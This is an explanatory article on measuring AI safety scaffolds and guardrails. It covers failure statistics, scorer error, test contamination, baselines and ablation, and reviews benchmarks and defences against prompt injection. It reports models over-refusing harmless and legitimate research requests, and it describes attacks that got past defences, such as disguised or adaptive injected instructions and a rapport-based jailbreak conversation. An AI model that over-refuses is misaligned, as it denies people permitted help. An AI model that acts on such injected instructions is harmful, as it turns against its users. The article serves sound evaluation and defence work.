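| Contextual | 100 | 85% | 7% |
| Copyright | 100 | 21% | 0% |
| All | 400 | 54% | 1.75% |

Harmful responses fell from 216 to 7. According to the post, the remaining 7 came from ambiguous situations where refusing could itself do harm, such as a request for help escaping danger by illegal means. The post concludes that alignment depends on the foundation from which a model reasons, and that SEED 4.1 changes this foundation while other methods only add constraints.

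The post links to the full prompt, the test prompts and the scripts for generating and scoring responses, and includes a welcome request for readers to rerun the test, attack the framework and publish any failures. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could repeat the run in six to eight hours. The post also lists what remained untested, including new kinds of attack, attacks optimised against the framework, long conversations and the effect on the model's other abilities. LessWrong automatically rejected the post because a detector rated the text as probably written by a language model. The rejection is not evidence about the result, but it meant that no readers commented on the post there.

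If the run went as described, chance cannot explain the fall from 216 to seven, so the prompt changed the model's responses. Its other effects are less clear. The test included no harmless requests, so it could not detect over-refusal, which a replication should measure first.

The 400 prompts were probably HarmBench's undisguised requests, although the post calls them adversarial. HarmBench has exactly 400 text behaviours, and the bare model's rates resemble those Mazeika and colleagues found when they made direct requests to the earlier Mistral (46% for standard behaviours and 86% for contextual ones). If the prompts were undisguised, the result supports a behaviour claim about users who openly ask for something harmful, but not a robustness claim.

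HarmBench's rules also forbid builders to tune a defence on the test behaviours. Of the 400 text behaviours, 80 are reserved for development and 320 for testing. The SEED 4.1 result covers all 400, and the post doesn't state which prompts its author consulted while writing the framework. A second table in the post, which sorts the same prompts by subject, lists 0% harmful responses for every subject, although the seven failures must fall under at least one of them. This is probably an error, and a list of the seven prompts with their responses would allow readers to check.

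### What seven failures in 400 can show

Even if the 400 prompts were a random sample of the requests that a system will receive, and the scorer made no mistakes, the observed failure rate of 1.75% would differ somewhat from the true rate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.6%. A true rate of 0.7% would produce seven or more failures about one time in 40, and a true rate of 3.6% would produce seven or fewer about as often. For the contextual prompts alone, seven failures in 100 give an interval from 2.9% to 13.9%.

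A score of zero also leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean trials leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

SEED 4.1 produced no failures on the 200 standard prompts, but its true failure rate on such prompts could still be 1.5%. If it had produced none in 400 prompts, the true rate could still have been 0.75%.

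Low rates per request add up when people make many requests. The probability of at least one failure in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1.75% and n = 100, the probability of at least one harmful response is 83%. The two ends of the confidence interval for p give about 50% and 97%. So a user who made 100 requests like those in the test would probably get at least one harmful response, even though the framework had removed nearly 97% of such responses.

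The same formula shows how many trials a stronger claim needs. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a builder needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 47,000. A service with that failure rate that handles a million requests daily could still fail up to 100 times a day.

### When test cases resemble each other

This arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. But if a system refuses one request to write a phishing email, it will probably refuse a slight rewording too, so the second case adds little information. Mazeika and colleagues merged the rewordings in AdvBench, an older set of harmful prompts, and found only 58 distinct behaviours.

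AgentDojo's cases share user tasks and attacker goals by design. The first version combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals within four simulated settings to make 629 cases. (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations in the current version.) Each attacker goal appears in about 23 cases, and some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Against GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of cases in the workplace-chat setting but never achieved a goal involving a Paris hotel.

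Statisticians allow for such grouping by calculating how many independent cases would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group. Suppose an agent resisted the attack in all 629 cases:

| Correlation within a goal | Effective number of cases | Highest plausible failure rate |
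|---|---|---|
| 0 | 629 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 52 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 27 | 10.5% |

Nobody knows in advance how strongly the outcomes of related test cases will correlate for a new system, but a builder can estimate the correlation from the results if some cases fail. A builder who reports a narrow interval from hundreds of related cases without making this estimate claims more than the test showed.

### Failures too rare to test for

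Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that should have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that such a program would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

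Repairing the program after each failure doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. They assumed the chance would keep falling at the same rate per bug removed. The programmers would then have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

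Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults cause failures less often, which makes them harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program must run for a long time without failing before testers can trust it even as much as they did before the repair.

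The point about repairs applies to scaffolds. If someone edited SEED 4.1 to address the seven failed prompts and reran the same 400, zero failures would show little, because the edit would have adapted the framework to the test and might cause failures on other prompts.

Butler and Finelli's argument may apply less to AI products, since few need the reliability of an aircraft and language models are easy to test in bulk. They accept that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than in real use. A screening system that reads 100 CVs a day meets both conditions, and running 30,000 test CVs would not cost much.

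However, this works only if the test CVs are representative. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that testers had no way to transfer a result from one environment to another. A bank's applicants may write very different CVs from a hospital's. Attackers make the problem worse, because they look for inputs on which the system fails. If one CV in a million defeats the system and an applicant can find it, the failure rate on random CVs is irrelevant to that applicant's chances. Systems that do well on a fixed set of attacks often do badly against attackers who adapt to the system.

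Testers also need to know whether each of the 30,000 results was right. They can usually check an aircraft program against a specification, but they often rely on another language model to score a language model's output.

### How often the scorer is wrong

HarmBench's main classifier agreed with human judgements on 93.2% of a sample of about 600 responses, better than any earlier scorer that Mazeika and colleagues tried. Still, an error rate of nearly 7% is large beside a reported failure rate of 1.75%. If a scorer catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

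reported rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

With a false-positive rate (f) of 7%, the classifier would have flagged about 28 harmless responses in the SEED 4.1 test. It flagged only seven responses in total, so its false-positive rate must have been lower there, presumably because plain refusals are easy to recognise. The number of harmful responses it missed is unknown. If it caught only half of the harmful responses and flagged no harmless ones, there would be 14 harmful responses in all. Nearly all the responses also included notes on the principles the model had considered, a format that might cause errors in a classifier trained on ordinary answers. A person could check the classifier's results by reading all 400 responses in a day or two.

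Different scorers may also measure different things. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used the scorers from five safety benchmarks to score responses to all five sets of prompts. The responses came from 13 open models, including the Mistral version used for SEED 4.1. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of responses to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses as unsafe. The strictest scorer in effect treats almost any answer as harmful, while the most lenient requires specific harmful details.

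Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this only suggestive because they had just 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whichever method was used, but one model in the middle moved across nine ranks. The benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation was only 0.29 for privacy. The owner of a CV-screening system could therefore infer little from a good privacy score on one benchmark about how the system would do on another.

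Attacks make responses even harder to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to HarmBench requests, some direct and some under attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to direct requests. Having the judges vote helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Copies of one model reviewing a plan can likewise miss the same problems.

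These figures come from an unusually hard sample. The human labellers saw only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. About 20% of the flagged responses were harmful. The study therefore shows that judges can wrongly flag many responses, but it does not measure how many harmful responses they miss overall.

A judge's false alarms make a system look less safe than it is, particularly when an attack involves many attempts. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, it would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 harmless responses. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the strongest, but correcting for false alarms made it the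 weakest.

A builder who wants to claim safety has more reason to worry about harm the judge misses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A scaffold that taught a model to apologise before doing something harmful could improve its score without making anyone safer. People should therefore label a random sample of the responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

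### Test items that leak into training

A published test can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then do well because it remembers the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on 20 benchmarks and four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. When given a few examples from a benchmark, some of the models wrote out other test questions with their answers. The paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked question marked wrong.

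How much a leaked test inflates a model's score depends on how the model is later trained and run. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested small models on a mathematics benchmark and found that further training on fresh data reduced the effect. Memorised performance was also fragile, and varied with the length of the solution and how randomly the model chose tokens. Repeating a test with more randomness might therefore help expose memorisation, though nobody has shown that this works for safety tests on large models.

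*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The paper suggests contamination as a possible cause, meaning that the model may have seen the published prompts in training. But the new prompts were also harder, because they presented harmful requests as professional work, while the published ones were openly harmful. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but either way the 91.0% was a poor guide to how the guardrail would do on unfamiliar prompts.

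*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for protectai-v2, a detector of prompt injection. The detector's F1 score, which combines how many attacks it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts it had not seen, it caught nothing and scored 0.000. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the 200 prompts came from a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and a harmful request need not contain an injection. The detector may therefore have failed partly because it was not trained for this task. On AgentDojo, which does test prompt injection, Debenedetti and colleagues found that what appears to be the same detector blocked many attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

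A test can also leak into a scaffold through its builder. If Mistral's training data had included HarmBench's prompts, this could have affected the model's scores both with and without SEED 4.1, so it would not easily explain the difference between them. If the framework's author had revised it while looking at the prompts, only the score with SEED 4.1 would have benefited. The best protection is for somebody else to write new test cases after the builder has finished the system, and to keep them private until the test.

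### Safer or only more capable?

Even a clean and well-scored test may measure the wrong thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A builder who moves a scaffold to a newer, more capable model could see the system's safety score rise and credit the scaffold, even though the bare model's score would have risen too.

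On AgentDojo, by contrast, more capable models tended to be easier to attack in 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because a weak model that falls for an injection often fails to carry out the attacker's instructions. Its low attack success rate then reflects incompetence, and could rise when the builder upgrades the model. HarmBench avoids much of this problem by counting clear attempts as well as successes, and Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness among models of the same family. On AgentDojo, testers can instead give the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request from its user. If the agent can't complete a goal, such as booking a hotel and sending an email, even when its user asks it to, its failure to do so for an attacker is no evidence of security.

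## Comparison with simpler alternatives

Builders usually report a scaffolded system's score next to the bare model's. An improvement shows that the scaffold changed something, but it is weak evidence for the ideas behind the scaffold. Some bare models refuse very little, and almost any instruction to be careful will make them refuse more. A system built on such a model would probably beat the bare model even if the system's distinctive features did nothing.

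In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early version of Mistral 7B complied fully with 128 of 200 unsafe questions. With a short guardrail prompt from the model's developer, it complied fully with seven. This fall of about 95% is close to the 97% that SEED 4.1 achieved with nearly 10,000 characters of text, though SEED 4.1 was tested on different requests and a later version of the model.

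### Choosing baselines

A builder who credits a scaffold's design with making a system safer has to rule out some duller explanations, and each needs its own baseline:

- A one-line safety instruction, such as a request to refuse anything harmful. If this does as well as the scaffold, the rest of the scaffold adds no measurable safety.
- A neutral prompt of equal length, such as a passage on an unrelated subject. Röttger and colleagues saw minimal changes of wording flip models between refusing and complying, and a long preamble might simply distract a small model. If neutral text lowers the harm rate as much, the scaffold's content is not the cause.
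- A system that refuses everything. It gets a perfect score on any test that contains only harmful requests. If the scaffold can't beat it on the reported measure, the measure leaves out usefulness.
- The same computing budget spent on repeated sampling, which means calling the bare model several times and taking the most common answer. This rules out the possibility that the extra calls, and not the way the scaffold organises them, produced the gain.
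- The best existing guardrail. If a filter that anyone can download does equally well, the system may be safe, but its builder has not improved on what was available.

Not every claim needs all five baselines. A builder who claims only that a system rarely gives harmful answers to ordinary users has to show that it doesn't achieve this by refusing their requests. The other baselines matter when the builder explains why the system is safe or claims that it is safer than the alternatives.

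For a fair comparison, the baseline should also run on the same model as the scaffold, and the builder should put some effort into it. If someone revises a scaffold for months and writes the one-line instruction in a minute, the difference in results partly reflects the difference in effort.

### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

XSTest contains 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. The safe questions share vocabulary with dangerous requests, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Most of the unsafe questions are small edits of safe ones, so a model that reacts to words like "kill" will get one of the pair wrong. Röttger and colleagues read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a refusal followed by an answer. They also tried a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, but it counted GPT-4's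 condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal.

The study tested two models with and without a safety prompt. The table gives full refusals only. Its last column, calculated from the other two, measures how well each system distinguishes safe questions from unsafe ones.

| System | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B with guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.5 |
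| Llama 2 70B | 97.5% | 14% | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B with original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% | 2.9 |

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals:

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

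The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A system that refuses at random has a d′ of zero, no matter how often it refuses.

Mistral's prompt made the model more likely to refuse and apparently better at choosing what to refuse, although the 0.8% represents only two questions. Llama's prompt seems only to have made the model more likely to refuse. It led to four more full refusals of unsafe questions and 60 more of safe ones. Even without the prompt, the model had not fully complied with any unsafe question. Meta removed the prompt after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others.

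Llama's case may be the more typical. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Every model was more willing to refuse when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. Average d′ changed much less, and was higher with prompts that asked for direct answers (2.46) than with prompts that asked the model to rely on evidence (2.25). Clearer instructions increased refusals but did not reliably improve them. The evidence is thinner for the most capable models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on at most 30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open models.

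XSTest soon became too easy, and Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all its safe questions. To build a harder test, they had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each as five harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless. The resulting 80,000 prompts include about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and they added 600 harmful prompts as a check. Because the hard prompts were selected using earlier refusals, refusal rates on them exaggerate what ordinary users experience, but they are useful for comparing systems.

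Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89). Adding a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers also increased both kinds of refusal, but the balance differed by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones. A builder therefore has to measure over-refusal again after moving a scaffold to a new model.

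Newer models still over-refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9% on the same set of biology prompts. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not track the level of risk.

### When the lowest harm rate is the worst choice

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its owner thinks that one harmful answer is as bad as 20 wrong refusals. These invented figures compare four systems:

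| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total cost, in wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 50 | 99 | 1,099 |
| One-line instruction | 10 | 297 | 497 |
| Elaborate scaffold | 5 | 2,970 | 3,070 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The system that refuses everything has the lowest harm rate, but it is the worst choice unless a harmful answer is far worse than a wrong refusal. Judged by harm rates alone, the scaffold would also rank above the one-line instruction, although it prevents only five more harmful answers and adds 2,673 wrong refusals. The scaffold is the better of the two only if a harmful answer is at least 535 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Above about 1,386 times, refusing everything is best, which means that the owner shouldn't offer the service. Some harms may be that grave, but readers can judge this only if they have both rates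 for the same system at the same settings.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a case almost as extreme in real tests. They added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a test in which agents hold conversations and carry out tasks with tools. Without a defence, a GPT-4o agent completed 52% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and 56% of attacks succeeded. With a prompt-injection detector, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks, so it had few chances to do anything wrong.

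### Specialised guardrails against a plain question

The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared commercial and open-source guardrails with about the simplest alternative, general-purpose models given a few lines of instructions to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*). Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 that use jailbreak techniques.

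GPT-4 caught about 87% of both direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. Nvidia's NeMo, the best of the five specialised systems in the main comparison, caught 86% of direct requests and 80% of jailbreaks but flagged 19% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard caught 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of direct harmful requests, apparently because it detected the form of known attacks and not their content. Its developers intended it to detect attacks, but a customer who bought it as general protection would have had almost no protection against direct harmful requests.

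Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general capability matters more than specialised design. The comparison with NeMo doesn't quite establish this, because NeMo ran an elaborate prompt on the older GPT-3.5. Isolating the effect of the elaborate prompt would require testing GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt too. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because it helped label the test prompts, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

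The BELLS score averages the two detection rates and then gives equal weight to avoiding false alarms:

score = ¼ × jailbreaks caught + ¼ × direct requests caught + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that blocks everything scores 0.5, and so does one that blocks nothing. LLM Guard scored 0.700 despite its 0.2%, so the separate rates are more informative than the combined score.

The study also found that models often answered requests they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking a model whether a request is harmful before letting it answer should therefore help, and a more complicated guardrail ought to beat this even simpler baseline.

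A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including newer guardrails, and found that a specialised system could now match the best general model on openly harmful requests. The specialised Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of them with no false alarms, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms. General models still did better on the jailbreak tests, where the median specialised system flagged 50% of harmless prompts and the median general model flagged 14%. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. Many of these harmless prompts were worded like jailbreaks, and ordinary customers seldom write that way, so the 81.9% figure overstates how often Lakera Guard would wrongly flag their prompts.

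For prompt injection, a small detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were asked about harm, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a better-suited question might narrow the gap. The best simple alternative therefore depends on the task and the date, so a builder whose system beat the leading guardrail of 2024 may not have beaten any alternative a customer would consider now.

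### One filter and four benchmarks

Defences against prompt injection have become elaborate, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues asked how far a simple one would get. Their Sanitizer is one extra call to a language model each time a tool returns something. The model sees the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. The same prompt served for every model and benchmark. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, they report:

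| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| CaMeL | 54% | 55% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |

Repeating the user's request halved the attack success rate without reducing task completion. The Sanitizer matched CaMeL's security and completed more tasks, though the CaMeL figures come from its developers' publication because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. A second filter, which removed unnecessary personal data from what the agent sent to tools, could not improve security because attack success was already zero, and it lowered task completion without attacks to 58%.

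The Sanitizer also reduced attack success to zero on τ-bench and to 0.3% or less on InjecAgent, a third benchmark. On the fourth, Agent Security Bench, 16% of attacks still succeeded, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute to flaws in the benchmark. Its software gave the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent had not selected them, then counted their use as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. A developer who compared a new defence with the original 74% would have mistaken the effect of fixing this flaw for an effect of the defence. The benchmark's measure of usefulness was also flawed, because an agent could get a perfect score by calling every available tool.

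The standard attacks are too weak to separate the Sanitizer from CaMeL, so the two zeros don't show that the defences are equally secure. Nor can CaMeL's zero justify its extra complexity. Many of the planted instructions had conspicuous formatting that made them easy to spot. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, they got past the Sanitizer in 30% of cases. Fixed templates that disguised the planted instruction as trustworthy data accounted for 12.5 percentage points, and attacks that adapted to the defence added the other 17.5. They did not try these attacks on CaMeL, whose guarantee depends on its code and not on recognising an attack.

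### Debate on an equal budget

In some scaffolds, several model instances debate. Each answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Debate usually beats a single answer, but it uses many more calls. In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* compared debate with simple majority voting on school mathematics problems. When both methods used the same number of responses, debate did significantly worse.

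*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) repeats the comparison with 23 small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine responses. They beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on a general knowledge test and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Debate had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model. This comparison still slightly favours debate, which uses more computation because the agents also process a growing transcript in later rounds.

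A debate between agents can use far more tokens than a single agent and still score lower. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that a Qwen model debating difficult knowledge questions got 60.7% right and used 17,401 tokens, while a single agent told to work carefully and check its answer got 66.7% right with 619 tokens. But the same instructions lowered another model's score on hard mathematics from 24.7% to 18.7%, so a simple baseline is not always a good one.

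These tests all measure accuracy. *RedDebate* (2025) reports a better result for debate on safety, where it reduced unsafe responses more than self-critique did, even when a single agent could keep revising until it had used about as many tokens as the debaters. That rules out extra revision as the explanation but leaves open whether debate would beat independent sampling, since an agent that revises its own answer may keep building on its first mistake. A majority vote over independent samples needs answers that can match, such as a guardrail's yes or no. For longer responses, the equivalent would be to draw several and have a checker choose the safest useful one, counting the checker's calls in the budget.

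### When a tie is good enough

A system that only equals its baseline may still be worth using. In the BELLS-O tests of harmful outputs, the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B caught 95.8% and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, and neither raised false alarms. But Qwen3Guard-8B took 0.13 seconds per check, compared with 1.12 for GPT-5.2, and cost $86 per million checks, compared with $950. A small open model is also easier to audit, because an auditor can rerun the exact version that made a disputed decision, while the provider of a hosted model may have replaced it. Even where a simpler filter blocks as many attacks as CaMeL, CaMeL's written plans let people see which actions the agent intended.

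These are good reasons to choose a system, but they change the claim from "safer" to "as safe, and cheaper", which needs evidence too. A test can fail to find a difference that exists. If two filters each miss five attacks out of 100, on separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference between their true miss rates runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take roughly 3,650 attacks per filter, or usually fewer if both filters face the same attacks and the builder compares the results case by case.

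## Removing or changing one component at a time

Beating a simpler system shows that a scaffold does something useful, but the improvement may come from one component, several together, or a feature its builder never thought of as a safety measure. Builders investigate this by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component at a time, rerunning the same test and measuring how much the result changes. Ablation shows which components they can drop, and it also tests their explanation of why the system is safe. If a critic keeps the CV-screening system from favouring young applicants, removing the critic should make the system favour them more.

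### Components that cover for each other

Suppose a builder gives a model a rule prompt, which lists what it must not do, and adds a critic to check its answers. These are invented rates of unsafe answers:

| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Without rule prompt | 40% | 12% |
| With rule prompt | 10% | 8% |

The rule prompt and the critic each prevent many unsafe answers alone, but they mostly prevent the same ones, so either can make up for the loss of the other. If the builder starts with the full system and removes only the rule prompt, unsafe answers rise from 8% to 12%. Removing only the critic raises them to 10%, and removing both raises them to 40%. A builder who tested only the single removals might conclude that neither component matters much and drop both to make the system cheaper.

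Adding components one at a time is also misleading, because each component's measured effect depends on the order. If the rule prompt comes first, it cuts unsafe answers by 30 percentage points and the critic cuts them by only 2 more. If the critic comes first, it cuts them by 28 points and the prompt cuts them by 4 more.

Statisticians say that two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The size of the interaction is

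both − prompt alone − critic alone + neither = 8 − 10 − 12 + 40 = 26 points

This would be zero if the two effects added up, but here they couldn't have, since separate cuts of 30 and 28 points would take the 40% rate below zero. A fairer comparison assumes that the components work independently. The prompt alone leaves a quarter of the unsafe answers and the critic alone leaves 30%, so together they would leave a rate of 40% × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3%. The actual rate is 8%, which shows that the two components prevent some of the same unsafe answers.

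Components can also depend on each other. A critic that only marks faults and a reviser that only acts on those marks are useless without each other. Removing either one loses the whole benefit, so ablating them one at a time would attribute all of it to each.

The remedy is to test every combination of components. This takes four versions of the system for two components, eight for three and 1,024 for ten, so builders of complicated scaffolds have to test components in groups or choose a subset of combinations. Each version also needs enough test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 8% and 10%, a builder needs about 3,200 cases per version, whereas about 35 are enough to tell 12% from 40%. An ablation that removes components from the full system and uses few test cases will therefore often show no statistically significant effect for any of them.

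*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a system with several defences leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks, but leaked 23 times, or about 0.5%, without its output filter. That difference of half a percentage point understates the filter's effect, because the system also leaked nothing when the filter was its only defence. These results don't show that the other defences prevent any leaks the filter would miss, but the paper argues for keeping them because they limited how serious the 23 leaks were.

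*AegisAgent* (2025) reports an ablation in which every removal hurt. The system protects software that recognises people's activities from sensor data. Its accuracy in detecting attacks fell to 53–57% without the component that cleans up inputs, and to 46–49% without the one that compares the prompt with the sensor data. So each of these components is needed when the rest are present, but their separate effects remain unknown. *MAS-Guard* (2026) does report separate effects. On Agent Security Bench, 15.0% of attacks succeeded when the only guard inspected each agent's inputs and tool calls, and 36.6% when the only guard judged whether behaviour fitted the system's tasks and roles. (Bhagwatkar and colleagues found flaws in this benchmark that can inflate such rates.)

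*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares an undefended system, two systems with one family of defences each, and a system with both families plus two extra controls. Because of the extra controls, the comparison can't show how the two families interact. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) avoids this problem. It varies how strongly an agent's software labels incoming messages as untrusted, and whether the attacker's message carries a forged label. Each of the four combinations runs 20 times for every pairing of three agent frameworks and five models, 1,200 runs in all. Varying both factors makes it possible to check whether a forged label cancels some of the benefit of a strong untrusted label.

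### Verified Relational Alignment

In October 2025, a LessWrong post introduced Verified Relational Alignment, a system prompt with three main components. The "Eris Protocol" tells the model to look for the strongest argument against whatever it has just claimed. The "Principle of Non-Subjugation" forbids it to give instructions for illegal or harmful acts. A partnership framing describes the model and user as "cosmic kin" because both consist of elements that formed in stars. However, the post's abstract gives a demand for intellectual honesty as the third component instead, and the prompt itself has more than three headed parts. The author would have to settle what the components are before running an ablation.

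The post tests two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with this prompt and with an ordinary one that asks the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Each model went through the same scripted ten-turn conversation once with each prompt. In the sixth turn, the user appeals to the rapport they have built up and asks for steps to get around encryption. Llama complied under the ordinary prompt and refused under the new one. Mistral refused both times. The post concludes that a carefully structured relationship of trust can strengthen a model's safety.

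That conclusion rests on one pair of answers. The models' settings made their output partly random, so the same prompt could produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. If Llama complied half the time under each prompt, a single run of each would still produce the reported pattern one time in four.

Even if repeated runs confirmed the difference, the partnership framing and the counterarguments might have contributed nothing to it. Under the Principle of Non-Subjugation, the boundary does not depend on rapport or trust, and the sixth turn tests almost exactly that. Llama cited the principle when it refused. The simplest explanation is that the model followed a direct instruction, which the author could check by adding only that instruction to the ordinary prompt.

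A commenter made much the same point, noting that the post did little to vary its own prompt. They were not surprised that extra imperatives in a system prompt would sometimes prevent unwanted behaviour. They asked what would happen if another statement of relatedness replaced "cosmic kinship", or if the other elements were changed or removed. They also suggested finding a serious jailbreaker to challenge the protocol.

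The author replied that ablation studies were "the critical next step" and listed several good ones: the prompt without cosmic kinship, the prompt without the Eris Protocol, each principle by itself, and an ordinary prompt of equal length. The author also wrote that the key innovation is not any individual component but "collaborative refusal", in which the model treats its limits as part of the partnership. If this means that the components achieve more together than separately, only a comparison of their combinations could support it. Including or omitting each of the three components gives eight prompts. Running the first six turns 50 times with each prompt on two models would produce 4,800 responses, which the author's own computer could probably generate within a few days.

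### Sixty thousand answers in four configurations

Gringras compared whole scaffolds on a much larger scale, then ran further experiments to find out which features caused the effects. Gringras first pre-registered the study, which means publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Without pre-registration, a researcher can try many analyses and report the one with the most striking result, often without intending to mislead. This is easy to do in scaffold studies because so many choices could affect the outcome. Gringras listed 29, such as which model judges the answers and how to treat answers that the scoring program can't read.

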